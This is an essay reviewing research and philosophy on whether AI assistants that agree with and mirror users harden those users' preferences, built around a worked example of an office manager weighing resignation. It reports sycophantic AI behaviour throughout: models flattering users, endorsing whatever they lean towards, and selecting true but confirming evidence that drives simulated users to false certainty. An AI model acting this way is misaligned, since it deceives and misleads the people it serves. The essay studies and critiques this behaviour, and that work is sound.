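# How AI assistants that defer to users and mirror their views change what those users prefer

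## What deference and mirroring are, and what it means to change a preference

People now bring AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decisions about work, money and relationships as well as questions of fact. An assistant defers to a user when it accepts the user's stated view or choice as final, either by agreeing with it or by not questioning it. Researchers disagree about whether deference leaves the user's preferences unchanged. Even if she seems to want the same thing after the conversation as before, her preference can harden, meaning that it keeps its direction but becomes more extreme, more certain or less open to revision.

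### Five answers to one question

For example, an office manager might tell an assistant that she is thinking of resigning. She has dreaded going in since a reorganisation last year. She has four months of savings and sees the choice as "my sanity or this job". She leans towards resigning and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant could answer in at least five ways.

| Kind of answer | What the assistant might write |
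|---|---|
| Affirmation | "You're right to go. It takes courage to see this so clearly." |
| Mirroring | "So it has come down to your sanity or this job, and the job has been winning for a year." |
| Withheld disagreement | "Only you can know whether it's time. This is your decision." |
| Both sides | "Leaving would end the dread. Against that, four months of savings may not cover a job search." |
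| Challenge | "Why resign before you have an offer? You could look while they are still paying you." |

Affirmation means saying that the user is right, or praising her view or choice. The sample answer does both, but *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a paper on measuring excessive compliments, notes that a model can agree with a user without praising her, or the reverse.

Mirroring means repeating a user's views, values or framing back to her. The mirroring answer keeps the manager's description of the choice as one between two options, which leaves out the possibility of job-hunting while on a salary, but it never tells her that she is right. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind these assistants. In the paper's terms, a model shows agreement sycophancy when it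 is overly agreeable or flattering, and perspective sycophancy when it excessively reflects the user's viewpoint. For example, a model can show perspective sycophancy by describing a news story from a user's political viewpoint without endorsing the politics.

An assistant withholds disagreement when it offers no judgement and tells the user that the decision is hers. Affirmation, mirroring and withheld disagreement are all ways of deferring. An assistant that sets out both sides or challenges the user is not deferring, because it gives her something to consider that she did not bring to the conversation.

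Suppose she next asks for a resignation letter. An assistant that writes it defers to her on action, meaning it does what she asked. It need not agree that resigning is wise, and could also tell her that her savings look thin. Deferring on judgement means agreeing that resigning is the right choice, or not questioning whether it is. The argument about hardening concerns only deference on judgement, but people easily confuse the two, and then a complaint about agreeable assistants sounds like a demand that they refuse to help.

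None of this is yet sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that depends on what the user wants to hear and not on the merits of the case. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places it at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity, which means that warmth is fine unless it keeps the user from getting an honest assessment. The manager may be right to leave, in which case "you're right" is correct. One answer can't show whether the assistant is being sycophantic, but comparing it with the answer to a second user might. If someone in the same office with the same savings leans towards staying, and the assistant says "you're right" to that person as well, it was probably agreeing with whatever each user already leaned towards.

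Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested whether models side with whoever is telling the story. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, had a model retell each story from the wrongdoer's side, and gave both versions to eleven models. On average, the models cleared the user in both versions 48% of the time. This test is less decisive for preferences than for moral disputes, because two people with identical facts can want different things from a job, and an assistant may be right to agree with both.

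Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they were divided over which behaviours qualify, with softened feedback and avoidance of critique among the doubtful cases. Of the 70 papers it reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly give way on checkable facts. Only 16 dealt with models that subtly favour the user's view on matters of opinion and preference, through framing or omission, as in the manager's mirroring answer. The choice of definition can reverse a result. A benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while *ELEPHANT* ranked Gemini the least sycophantic.

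### Preferences, beliefs and attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". The manager, for example, prefers leaving her job to staying. A belief concerns a matter of fact, such as how long someone with her experience takes to find work. An attitude, as psychologists usually measure it, rates one thing on a scale from bad to good without comparing it to another. Attitudes and preferences can therefore change separately. If a conversation makes the manager feel warmer about leaving and equally warmer about her present job, her attitude to leaving has improved but her preference has not changed.

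Preferences between actions depend on beliefs about what the actions will lead to, and those beliefs can change while the ranking of the actions stays the same. Someone may prefer leaving to staying both before and after an assistant agrees with them, yet come away expecting different results from leaving. A ranking records only which option they prefer, so it shows no change, which is a large part of why agreement looks harmless.

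In a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the desirability of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose the manager values leaving and finding a better job at 10, leaving and not finding one at 0, and staying at 5. If she thinks her chance of finding a better job is 60%, leaving is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and she narrowly prefers it. An assistant then assures her that someone with her record will have no trouble, and her estimate rises to 90%, which makes leaving worth 9. Her ranking of the options and the value she puts on each outcome have not changed, but her estimate would now have to fall by 40 percentage points, rather than 10, to make her indifferent.

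Philosophers call such a change doxastic, meaning that it comes from a change in belief. In a valuational change, a person's basic evaluations shift, as they would if the manager came to care less about security. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes of taste are really changes of information, and economists largely followed them. According to the Encyclopedia entry, though, belief-based models probably can't cover every case. Whether a preference hardens through belief or through valuation affects what could be done about it. Labour-market figures can correct an inflated estimate of 90%, but they can't reverse a change in how much the manager values security.

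Few experiments measure preferences in this sense. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, observe that other studies of sycophancy's effects examine beliefs and attitudes, not choices. For example, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured people's attitudes on political topics such as gun control, and how certain they were of them. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions in thirty tasks, which included dividing up an investment portfolio and giving money away. But decisions don't measure preferences alone, because they depend on what a person believes as well as what she wants.

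People's ratings can differ widely from what they do. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites reviews finding that intentions explain between 18% and 23% of the variance in behaviour, and that medium-to-large changes in intention bring only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. A shift on an attitude scale after one chat is therefore fairly indirect evidence about preferences.

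### Four things that can change

Direction is which way a view points, and extremity is how far it lies from the midpoint of the scale. On the seven-point scales that Conner and Norman describe, 4 is neutral and anything above it is favourable, so a person who moves from 5 to 7 keeps her direction and becomes more extreme. They reanalysed a study of almost 1,000 adults who had said how strongly they intended to get the recommended amount of exercise over the next month. Of those who answered 5, 28% later reported doing it, compared with 33% of those who answered 6 and 51% of those who answered 7. These are differences between people, so they don't prove that pushing one person up the scale would make her exercise, but they suggest that behaviour can vary a lot among people who are all in favour.

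Certainty is how sure a person is of a view, whichever way the view leans and however extreme it is. The manager might lean only slightly towards leaving and be quite sure that a slight lean is right. Some psychologists divide certainty into clarity (being sure what one's view is) and correctness (being sure that it is the right view). *Values and attitude certainty*, a study of how people resist persuasion, measures both, along with a general question about confidence. Mirroring might increase clarity more, while affirmation might increase correctness more, but this is conjecture.

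Openness to alternatives matters most to the argument and is the hardest of the four to observe. Conner and Norman treat resistance to change as part of the definition of a strong attitude, and extremity and certainty only as predictors of strength. So if certainty rises, we have reason to expect less openness, but we haven't measured it. To measure it, an experimenter would have to wait until after the manager's chat, give her a good reason to stay, and see whether her preference shifted.

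### What the agreeing assistant is compared with

When an experiment finds that an agreeing assistant hardens users' views, it means those views ended up firmer than in a comparison condition. That condition varies between experiments and may be no assistant, a balanced assistant or one that challenges the user.

Comparing an agreeable assistant with no assistant shows the overall effect of consulting it. This comparison comes closest to using the inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed had the assistant done nothing. Comparing it with a balanced assistant comes nearer to isolating the effect of agreement, because both supply conversation and information. A challenging assistant pushes against the user's views, so its gap from an agreeable one is the widest of the three. That gap is also the hardest to interpret, because either assistant could have produced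 it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week study with 1,364 participants that included all these conditions. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their perspectives than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one, which presented several perspectives and took no side. It is therefore at least as natural to say that challenge made people less sure as that agreement made them surer. A comparison with the challenging assistant alone would have suggested the second explanation.

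Conlon and Schwardmann, who measured choices, also found that the result depended on the comparison group. People who started with opposite leanings ended up further apart after chatting with a more sycophantic assistant than after chatting with the ordinary one, but not detectably further apart than people who had no chat.

Hedrih (2026) describes another kind of control in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Rathje and colleagues had some participants talk to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. These participants still had the experience of chatting, but not about a political topic.

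A simple before-and-after measure is weaker than any of these. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they discussed a question with an assistant. The rise did not differ significantly between the assistant with an objective persona, the ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. Someone who looked only at the sycophantic groups would have attributed the rise to sycophancy, even though it also occurred with the other assistants.

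### Why assistants agree

Human flatterers usually want something, and skilled ones steer the conversation towards chances to praise. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that an assistant has no such self-interest and mostly reacts, agreeing once the user has made her view clear. This tendency to agree comes at least partly from training. Developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. This process rewards agreement if the people comparing answers prefer it.

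Matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which AI answers people preferred, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used GPT-4 to label the features of 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared, then fitted a statistical model to those comparisons. Human ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy, since optimizing answers more strongly for a preference model's scores increased some forms of it and reduced others. Later models were sycophantic too. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

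*ELEPHANT* describes what these behaviours have in common using the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on or corrected. An assistant protects positive face when it validates the user's feelings and views, or takes her side in a conflict, whichever side she is on. It protects negative face when it gives vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepts her framing without examining it.

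Telling the manager that she is right serves her positive face, and telling her that only she can decide serves her negative face. Mirroring can do either, since it may convey approval of what she wants or avoid correcting her framing of the choice as "my sanity or this job". Face theory therefore groups withheld disagreement with affirmation, but this grouping can't show that the two have the same effect on the reader.

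Raters appear to reward both deference and mirroring. Cheng and colleagues scored 10,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that developers use to make assistants helpful and harmless. Validation and indirectness were both slightly but significantly more common in the answers people had preferred. Indirectness appeared in 47% of preferred answers and 41% of rejected ones. Preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing equally often, 55% of the time.

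## The case for deference as the neutral fallback

Raters' taste for validation and indirectness is a problem only if assistants should do something other than defer, and defenders of deference think they usually shouldn't. They argue that when a user states a preference, the assistant should let it stand, because any other response replaces it with someone else's. Defenders needn't think the user's preference is a good one. They hold that deferring is what an assistant does when it stops trying to influence anyone.

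### Four arguments for deferring

Whether the office manager should resign depends on how much she values relief from dread and how much she values security, and only she can say. An assistant that argues against resigning has to use someone else's priorities, perhaps those of the people whose writing it learned from or the company that trained it, and nobody has shown that these suit her life better than her own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rulebook for its models, argues similarly that models often face questions with no moral answer everyone could accept, and that greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. A more intelligent assistant would therefore be no better placed to choose the manager's priorities. It would also know little about her, since a model rarely knows a user's full situation.

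An assistant's ignorance of a user's values justifies only some deference, though. In the earlier calculation, the manager decides how much each outcome is worth to her, but her 60% chance of finding a better job is an estimate about the labour market, which the assistant may well know more about than she does. Not knowing her values is no reason to withhold what it knows about jobs. It is also a poor reason to tell her "You're right to go", because the assistant would be endorsing a decision it can't judge.

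Defenders of deference would say that even if an assistant knew what was best for a user, the choice would still be the user's, because the user will live with the result and because running one's own life includes making bad choices. John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force them to do something. OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), applies the same idea to opinions, and calls forming them "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Non-directive therapists take a similar attitude to their clients.

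But Mill also thought that one may reason with such a person, plead with them and try to persuade them. The manager can have authority over the decision even if someone tries to change her mind first. To justify an assistant that keeps its doubts to itself, defenders must also claim that persuasion by an assistant differs from persuasion by a friend. Perhaps it does, since an assistant never tires, can argue fluently for almost anything and bears none of the consequences. But all of this is equally true of an assistant that agrees with her.

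The argument from scale is probably the best of the four. A small bias that everyone shares can move a society further than larger biases that differ from person to person. More than a billion people now use AI, and a few companies train most of the assistants they talk to. A friend who thinks everyone should keep a steady job misleads a handful of people, and some other friend errs in the opposite direction. If the errors are independent and typically about 10 points on some scale, the average error across a million people is about 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. If one assistant shifts everyone's view by 2 points in the same direction, the average is off by 2 points however many people use it.

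If an assistant does not defer to its users, someone also has to decide which views it favours. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. Critics of AI companies share this worry. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe AI labs that define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience as exercising private, unaccountable sovereignty.

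However, agreeing with everyone is also a single policy that a few companies apply to all their users. It doesn't tilt people in one direction, but if agreement hardens views, it pushes people outwards from wherever they started. Two people at −10 and +10, for example, might move to −12 and +12. The gap between them would grow from 20 to 24, but a calculation about averages would miss this because their average would still be zero. Defenders of deference can answer that they would rather have a society of people who hold their own differing views too firmly than one that a company has nudged towards agreement. That preference seems reasonable, but defenders who give this answer are choosing between two effects and no longer claiming that deference has none.

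The last argument is that agreement can't be manipulation if manipulation means steering someone towards a goal of one's own, as a salesman steers a customer towards buying. An assistant that agrees with whatever it hears has no such goal for the manager, since it would have agreed just as readily if she had leaned towards staying. OpenAI relies on much the same idea when it forbids its models to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" or to pursue extra goals such as selling subscriptions.

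The argument that a deferential assistant has no aim for what users should think mostly answers the charge of manipulation. Training on people's ratings may give the assistant the aim of winning their approval, but that differs from aiming to make them hold a particular view of, say, their jobs. The argument doesn't establish neutrality, though, because something can change people without aiming to, as antihistamines do when they make people drowsy.

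These arguments make a strong case against an assistant that campaigns for its own idea of how people should live, and a fair case for withholding a verdict on the manager's values. Their support for affirming and mirroring users' views is much weaker. Only the arguments about scale and manipulation apply to an answer like "You're right to go". They apply because a policy of agreement doesn't push users as a whole in any one direction, but that leaves open how it affects each user.

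### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI began with something close to plain deference. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its models' default behaviours. By February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a balance in which models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should also work to understand users' goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. The October 2025 version of the spec explains both parts of this balance at length. That December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced additional principles for users under 18.

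In one example from the October version, a user who isn't sure they still like their partner asks whether to break up. OpenAI approves of an answer that says only the user can decide, then asks what was happening when their feelings started to change. It rejects a flat yes because that decides for the user. The approved answer starts by withholding disagreement, but the follow-up question gives the user something to think about.

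OpenAI is much stricter about flattery. It wants a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", and it tells the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. It also rules out white lies. For example, if a user asks whether his girlfriend will ever forgive him for cheating, the assistant may not reply that she surely will if he is truly sorry. OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information as lying if that information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It compares a good assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back on a request that runs against the user's best interests and then respects the user's final decision.

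Anthropic makes the same two demands in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. It should also be honest even when that is unwelcome, and it shouldn't flatter.

An assistant can usually be both respectful and candid, for example by writing the manager's letter and mentioning her thin savings. The two demands conflict when stating a relevant fact would also put pressure on the user's choice. By OpenAI's standard of honesty, the assistant should probably mention that she could look for another job while still employed, an option that "my sanity or this job" leaves out. But mentioning it implies that she has framed the problem wrongly, and she may well take it as advice to stay. The break-up example is little help here, because that user asked an open question,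 whereas the manager had already framed the choice and was leaning one way.

One of OpenAI's rules poses a problem for defenders of deference. OpenAI writes that refusing to discuss a polarising topic or event is "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo narrative. The company had in mind subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre, but if an assistant can endorse the prevailing account of a historical event by staying silent, it is hard to see why it couldn't endorse the manager's account of her job in the same way. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the argument about manipulation, since an assistant can refuse to discuss something without aiming to influence the user's views.

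Letting users choose would remove some of the conflict. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction, so that the assistant doesn't agree just because the mood of the conversation seems to call for it. A manager can ask for support by writing "I've decided, just back me up tonight," but merely sounding upset doesn't count as an instruction.

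All of this describes what developers intend. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the withdrawn GPT-4o update as a violation, since the *Model Spec* already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI accepts that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour. The published rules are therefore a weak guide to what an assistant will do when respect and candour conflict, and raters' preferences give some reason to expect it to agree with the user.

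### What users want

Defenders of deference can also point out that many users dislike the idea of an AI that influences them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote a few sentences, in their own words, telling an AI model how to behave. The researchers sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. People rejected influence more often than any other trait, with about 18% opposing it and only 12 people asking for it. Some of the objectors wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others worried about bias from designers, companies, governments or religious bodies.

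The 18% figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers counted objections to a biased AI together with objections to an influential one. The figure also covers only objections that respondents raised unprompted, and many of the other 82% might have objected to influence if asked directly. Two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, despite the number of countries they came from.

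*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment on what people like when they use an assistant, rather than what they say they want in a survey. In it, 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with an assistant randomly assigned to argue for or against the proposition. People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive than one that opposed it, and were more satisfied with it. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3.

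People's opinions changed more when the assistant disagreed with them. Defenders of deference could hardly hope for a better result, because people preferred the agreeing assistant and it changed their opinions less. But the study compared the agreeing assistant with one that argued against people, not with having no assistant. It also measured people's positions on the topic, not how certain they were or how open they were to changing their minds.

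Part of the gap may also be a statistical artefact. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nothing persuades them. This shift would look like persuasion by an opposing assistant, and it would hide some persuasion by an agreeing one. Eder and colleagues considered a different explanation, that people who already agreed could not move much further along the scale. They thought this was unlikely to be the main explanation because only 3% had started at the end of the scale.

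Hall and Hart (2026) compared agreement with challenge on more personal matters. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 participants each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model without special instructions. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

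People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and Lee points out that Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone went on to make a better decision. Lee also doesn't say how large the differences were. The finding that people like validation is consistent with other evidence, though. The radio station WYSU (2026) reports that Cheng also found people preferred an AI that affirmed them to one that told them they might be wrong, and had more confidence in the affirming one.

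People don't want an AI to influence them, and they like it when an AI agrees with them. An agreeable assistant satisfies both preferences only if agreement isn't itself an influence, which is the point in dispute. Someone who tells an AI to leave the decision to her might be just as content with an answer that sets out both sides. Most people in the survey did not ask for agreement as such. Truthfulness was requested by 49%, a variety of viewpoints or sources by 10%, and obedience by 5%.

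People may also misjudge whether they are getting what they asked for. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people found assistants that shared their opinions more persuasive, although those assistants changed their opinions less. A user who wants to avoid influence could easily pick the wrong assistant if they judge by how persuasive it feels.

Eder and colleagues suggest that people may come to prefer extroverted assistants simply from using them, since repeated exposure tends to increase affinity. Their suggestion concerns extroversion, but the same reasoning applies to agreement. Lee describes a loop in which training on people's ratings makes models agreeable and people then return to the agreeable models. If exposure to agreement makes people like it more, that liking is weaker evidence for deference than it first appears. Single conversations can't settle whether this happens,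 which would take experiments that let people choose between assistants after using them for some time.

### Would the user endorse the change?

Even if agreement does harden preferences, a person might be glad of it. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires, which he called second-order. An addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. If he takes it anyway, he acts on a desire he would like to be rid of, and Frankfurt thought this made him unfree in a way that a willing addict is not. For the manager, the question is whether she would want the firmer preference she has after the conversation.

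The answer depends on what became firmer. Suppose she had already thought the matter through and was only putting off a step she believed in. If hearing "You're right to go" gave her the nerve to take it, she might well be grateful, even after learning that the assistant says this to everyone. But suppose the reassurance inflated her estimate of her chances, as in the earlier calculation. She holds that estimate because she thinks it is accurate, so if she learned that the assistant would have encouraged a colleague who wanted to stay just as much, she would have no reason to keep the higher figure and presumably wouldn't want to. Some hardening can therefore pass Frankfurt's test, but inflated beliefs are the least likely to pass because few people would knowingly keep them.

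A well-known weakness of the test is that second-order desires also have causes. An assistant that tells the manager "It takes courage to see this so clearly" praises her decisiveness as well as her wish to leave. If she comes to want to be someone who doesn't second-guess herself, she will endorse her new certainty, and the conversation will have produced both the certainty and the endorsement.

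In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examines adaptive preferences, which people adjust to their situation without noticing. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he thought compatible with autonomy. A liking for agreeable assistants could be adaptive in Elster's sense. If the ordinary chatbot behaves much like a validating one, as Hall and Hart found, many users will rarely meet an assistant that challenges them, and may decide that being challenged is unpleasant without having experienced it much.

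The comparison is imperfect because the user, unlike the fox who can't reach the grapes, can get a challenge by asking for one. Elster also held that a want can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to act on it and free not to. By that standard, the objection doesn't apply to the preference of someone who has used both kinds of assistant, can easily switch, and still picks the agreeable one.

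Defenders of deference also argue that neither the assistant nor the company behind it can observe what the manager would want on reflection. Both have to guess, and their own ideas about what a reflective person wants will influence the guess. Overriding what she wants now because of that guess, they say, is paternalism. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers could ignore people's actual wishes by claiming to serve their "real" selves. A company that trained its assistant to serve its users' better selves would be doing this to far more people than most rulers ever governed. Judging the assistant by the preference she started with would avoid the guess, but that standard has its own problems.

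OpenAI already makes a small guess of this kind. It says its assistant should assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for the pursuit of truth, among other things. It also says this assumption must never override instructions, and with that limit the assumption seems hard to object to.

The charge of paternalism also requires a wish that the assistant overrides. The manager asked what the assistant thinks. Telling her that four months may not cover a job search doesn't go against anything she has said she wants, and she can ignore it. That changes if she replies that she knows about the money, has made up her mind and would like some encouragement and a letter. She might on reflection have been better off hearing more doubts, but an assistant that insisted on raising them would be replacing her plain request with its guess about her.

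## The case that agreement hardens what it agrees with

The manager asked the assistant what it thinks, so she will probably hear "You're right to go" as a judgement of her plan, even if the assistant would have agreed with any plan. Critics of deference say she may then take the agreement as evidence that resigning is wise. They say she may also enjoy the agreement and so voice her view more often, or grow surer of the view because someone shares it or because she keeps repeating it. None of this requires the assistant to want anything from her or her to be unusually gullible. The explanations lead to different predictions, and some apply to questions of fact but not to matters of taste.

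### Agreement taken as evidence

Suppose the manager is 60% sure that resigning is a good plan, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She thinks the assistant endorses 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, so an endorsement is twice as likely if her plan is good. By Bayes' rule, an endorsement should double her odds to 3, or 75%. If she asks twice more in slightly different words and treats each endorsement as independent, her odds reach 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or about 92%. At that point she may well stop considering alternatives.

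The three answers aren't really independent, because the same model gave them after reading much the same story. If she realised this, she would stay close to 75%. She may also be wrong about how selective the assistant is. If it endorses 95% of plans, whether good or bad, its endorsement is no evidence that her plan is good, and she should still be at 60% however often she asks.

Her confidence drifts upwards because she is mistaken about the assistant. If it behaved as she believes, she would hear an endorsement 64% of the time and rise to 75%, and hear an objection 36% of the time and fall to 33%. These average out at 60%, where she started. With an assistant that endorses 95% of the time, her average confidence after one answer is 73%. On this account, agreement should harden views most in people who think the assistant is selective, and not at all in people who know it agrees with everyone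 and correct for that.

An assistant can have the same effect without endorsing anything, by supplying examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a person has seen some evidence and considers several hypotheses. She picks one at random, with each hypothesis's chance equal to the probability she gives it, and tells a chatbot her guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws its next example from the real world. After enough of these examples, she favours whichever hypothesis fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from the world as it would be if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, and treats the example as fresh evidence.

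Batista and Griffiths proved that, averaged over all the guesses people might make and the examples they might get, belief in each hypothesis *h* stays where it was:

E[p(*h* | old evidence, new example)] = p(*h* | old evidence)

This happens because, overall, the chatbot produces examples in exactly the proportions people already expected. Each person, however, keeps getting examples that suit her own guess and becomes steadily surer of it, even if she is unbiased and doesn't want flattery. Imagine 100 people who each give rule A a 60% chance and rule B a 40% chance. About 60 will guess A and 40 will guess B. After many tailored examples, the 60 are almost certain of A and the 40 are almost certain of B. The average belief in A is still 60%, and nobody has learned which rule is right.

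To test the model, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. A natural guess is "numbers that go up by 2", but the rule was only that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot.

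| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the task with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points among people who got sequences that fitted their guesses, and by 5.4 points among those who used a chatbot given no special instructions. It fell by 20.6 points among people whose sequences contradicted their guesses, and by 56.8 points among those who got random sequences. The chatbot with no special instructions was statistically equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed guesses, both in how many people found the rule and in how their confidence changed.

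Users of the ordinary chatbot and the random one ended up 62 points apart in confidence, but only about 5 of those points came from a rise. The rest came from falling confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tailored examples keep unwarranted confidence from falling than that they raise it. There was no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether people would have become 5 points surer just by thinking about the puzzle for three rounds. Dropout may also have affected the averages, since 16.1% of the people who got random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who got confirming ones.

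The group that received praise did no worse than the group with the ordinary chatbot. Its slightly higher success rate could easily be chance, but the result suggests that compliments mattered less than the choice of examples. For the manager, the equivalent would be an assistant that answers with three true stories about people who left miserable jobs and flourished. Without praising her or telling her anything false, it could lead her to think she knows how often leaving goes well, when she has only heard about cases where it did.

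### What happens over a long conversation

Real users also react to what they hear, and their reactions influence the next answer. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who, within weeks of conversations with a chatbot, came to believe that he was living in a false universe.

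Their simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. In each round she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice an answer the surer she is of it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time, and tells her about one. If it replies impartially, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If it replies sycophantically, it makes whichever claim would most increase her confidence in what she just said, whether or not the claim is true. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

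Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she must hear twelve more reports for the wrong answer than against it to become 99% sure of it. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. With a fully sycophantic one, it happens in half of them, and the opinion she first voices determines which answer she comes to believe. Even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic, she becomes sure of the wrong answer significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that makes false claims at random misleads her less often than a sycophantic one, because its errors don't depend on her opinions.

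Chandra and colleagues then required the chatbot to report only true evidence. She went wrong less often, but still more often than with a chatbot that didn't flatter her. Suppose she has just voiced the wrong answer. A piece of evidence picked at random supports it 40% of the time. If the chatbot can choose between two pieces, the chance that at least one supports her answer is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and the chatbot can report that one. If it flatters her every time, she hears support for her mistake more often than not, which makes her more likely to repeat it in the next round.

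The simulated user did much better when she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and could estimate how often. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she tended to notice the pattern and stop trusting it. She found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts that flattered her than when it made things up.

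These simulations show that agreement can make someone very sure of a falsehood even if she reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. They can't show how often this happens to real people. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while the manager can check a bank statement and talk to colleagues and perhaps a sceptical sister. The simulated user also begins undecided, so the simulations mostly show a chance remark growing into a conviction rather than an existing preference hardening. Chandra and colleagues found that the simulated user went wrong less often if she started out leaning towards the truth.

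Both models show how agreement can push people apart without steering them towards any one answer. A further question is whether such effects also build up across a whole population, for example because developers train later AI models on the resulting conversations.

### Agreement as a reward

Agreement might also harden opinions in a way that has little to do with evidence. In behaviourist psychology, a reinforcer is an event that makes people more likely to repeat the behaviour it follows. Some behaviourists thought agreement was a reinforcer, so people would state opinions more often when others agreed with them.

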